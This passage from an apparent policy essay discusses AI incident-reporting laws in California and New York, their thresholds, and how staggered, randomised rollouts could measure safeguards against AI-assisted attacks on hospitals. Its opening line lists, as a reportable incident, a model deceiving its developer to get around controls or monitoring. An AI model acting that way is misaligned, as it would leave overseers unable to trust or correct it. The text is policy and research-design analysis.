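- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Most misuse could qualify only under the second heading, which has a high threshold. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to help break into a hospital and caused $20 million of damage, the developer would not normally have to report it. The developer would not have to report thousands of failed attempts either.

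New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will come faster, but there probably won't be many more of them, because the Act's definition of an incident closely follows California's.

These laws are meant to alert governments to disasters and serious warning signs, and they may do that well, but they will not produce the kind of count that made the mpox studies possible. German doctors had to report every diagnosed case of mpox within 24 hours, however mild. About 60 people died in the American outbreak, so a health agency that recorded only events with more than 50 deaths could not have followed it until it was nearly over.

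A more useful system for researchers would collect brief, confidential reports of smaller incidents from both providers and victims. Each report could give the date, the type of harm, the model if known and the safeguards in place. Reports from victims would be essential because even a complete record from providers would leave out incidents involving open-weight models run on private computers.

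### A study that could separate the causes

A government could create a comparison group by introducing a safeguard in stages. For example, if it could not help all hospitals find and repair software flaws at the same time, it could draw lots to decide the order, much as Washington State did when it introduced treatment packs for patients' partners. Researchers would compare attacks in the same month on hospitals that had already received help and on those still waiting. A general rise or fall in attacks would affect both groups, so researchers would not mistake it for an effect of the programme.

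The study would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of hospitals have a serious break-in each year, that the help halves this risk, and that hospitals have the help for half the year on average. With 300 hospitals, researchers would expect about 8 break-ins without help and 4 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 3,000, they would expect about 75 and 38, which would be fairly clear evidence that the help works.

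Attackers could still distort the result by switching hospitals. If every attack the programme stopped at one hospital moved to another still waiting for help, there would be about 112 break-ins at the waiting hospitals and 38 at those that had been helped. The programme would appear to prevent two-thirds of break-ins, but the total would be the same as before. Researchers could look for this by helping nearly all the hospitals in some regions and only a few in others, then comparing the regional totals. The Finnish trial of HPV vaccination assigned whole communities for a similar reason, to measure effects on unvaccinated people.

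Randomly assigning accounts to an old or a new classifier would reveal less about serious misuse, since an attacker with several accounts could use whichever one had the weaker classifier. In the hospital study, researchers can also count unrepaired flaws, which are much more common than break-ins, so a change would show up sooner. If flaws fell but break-ins did not, the attackers were probably getting in some other way.
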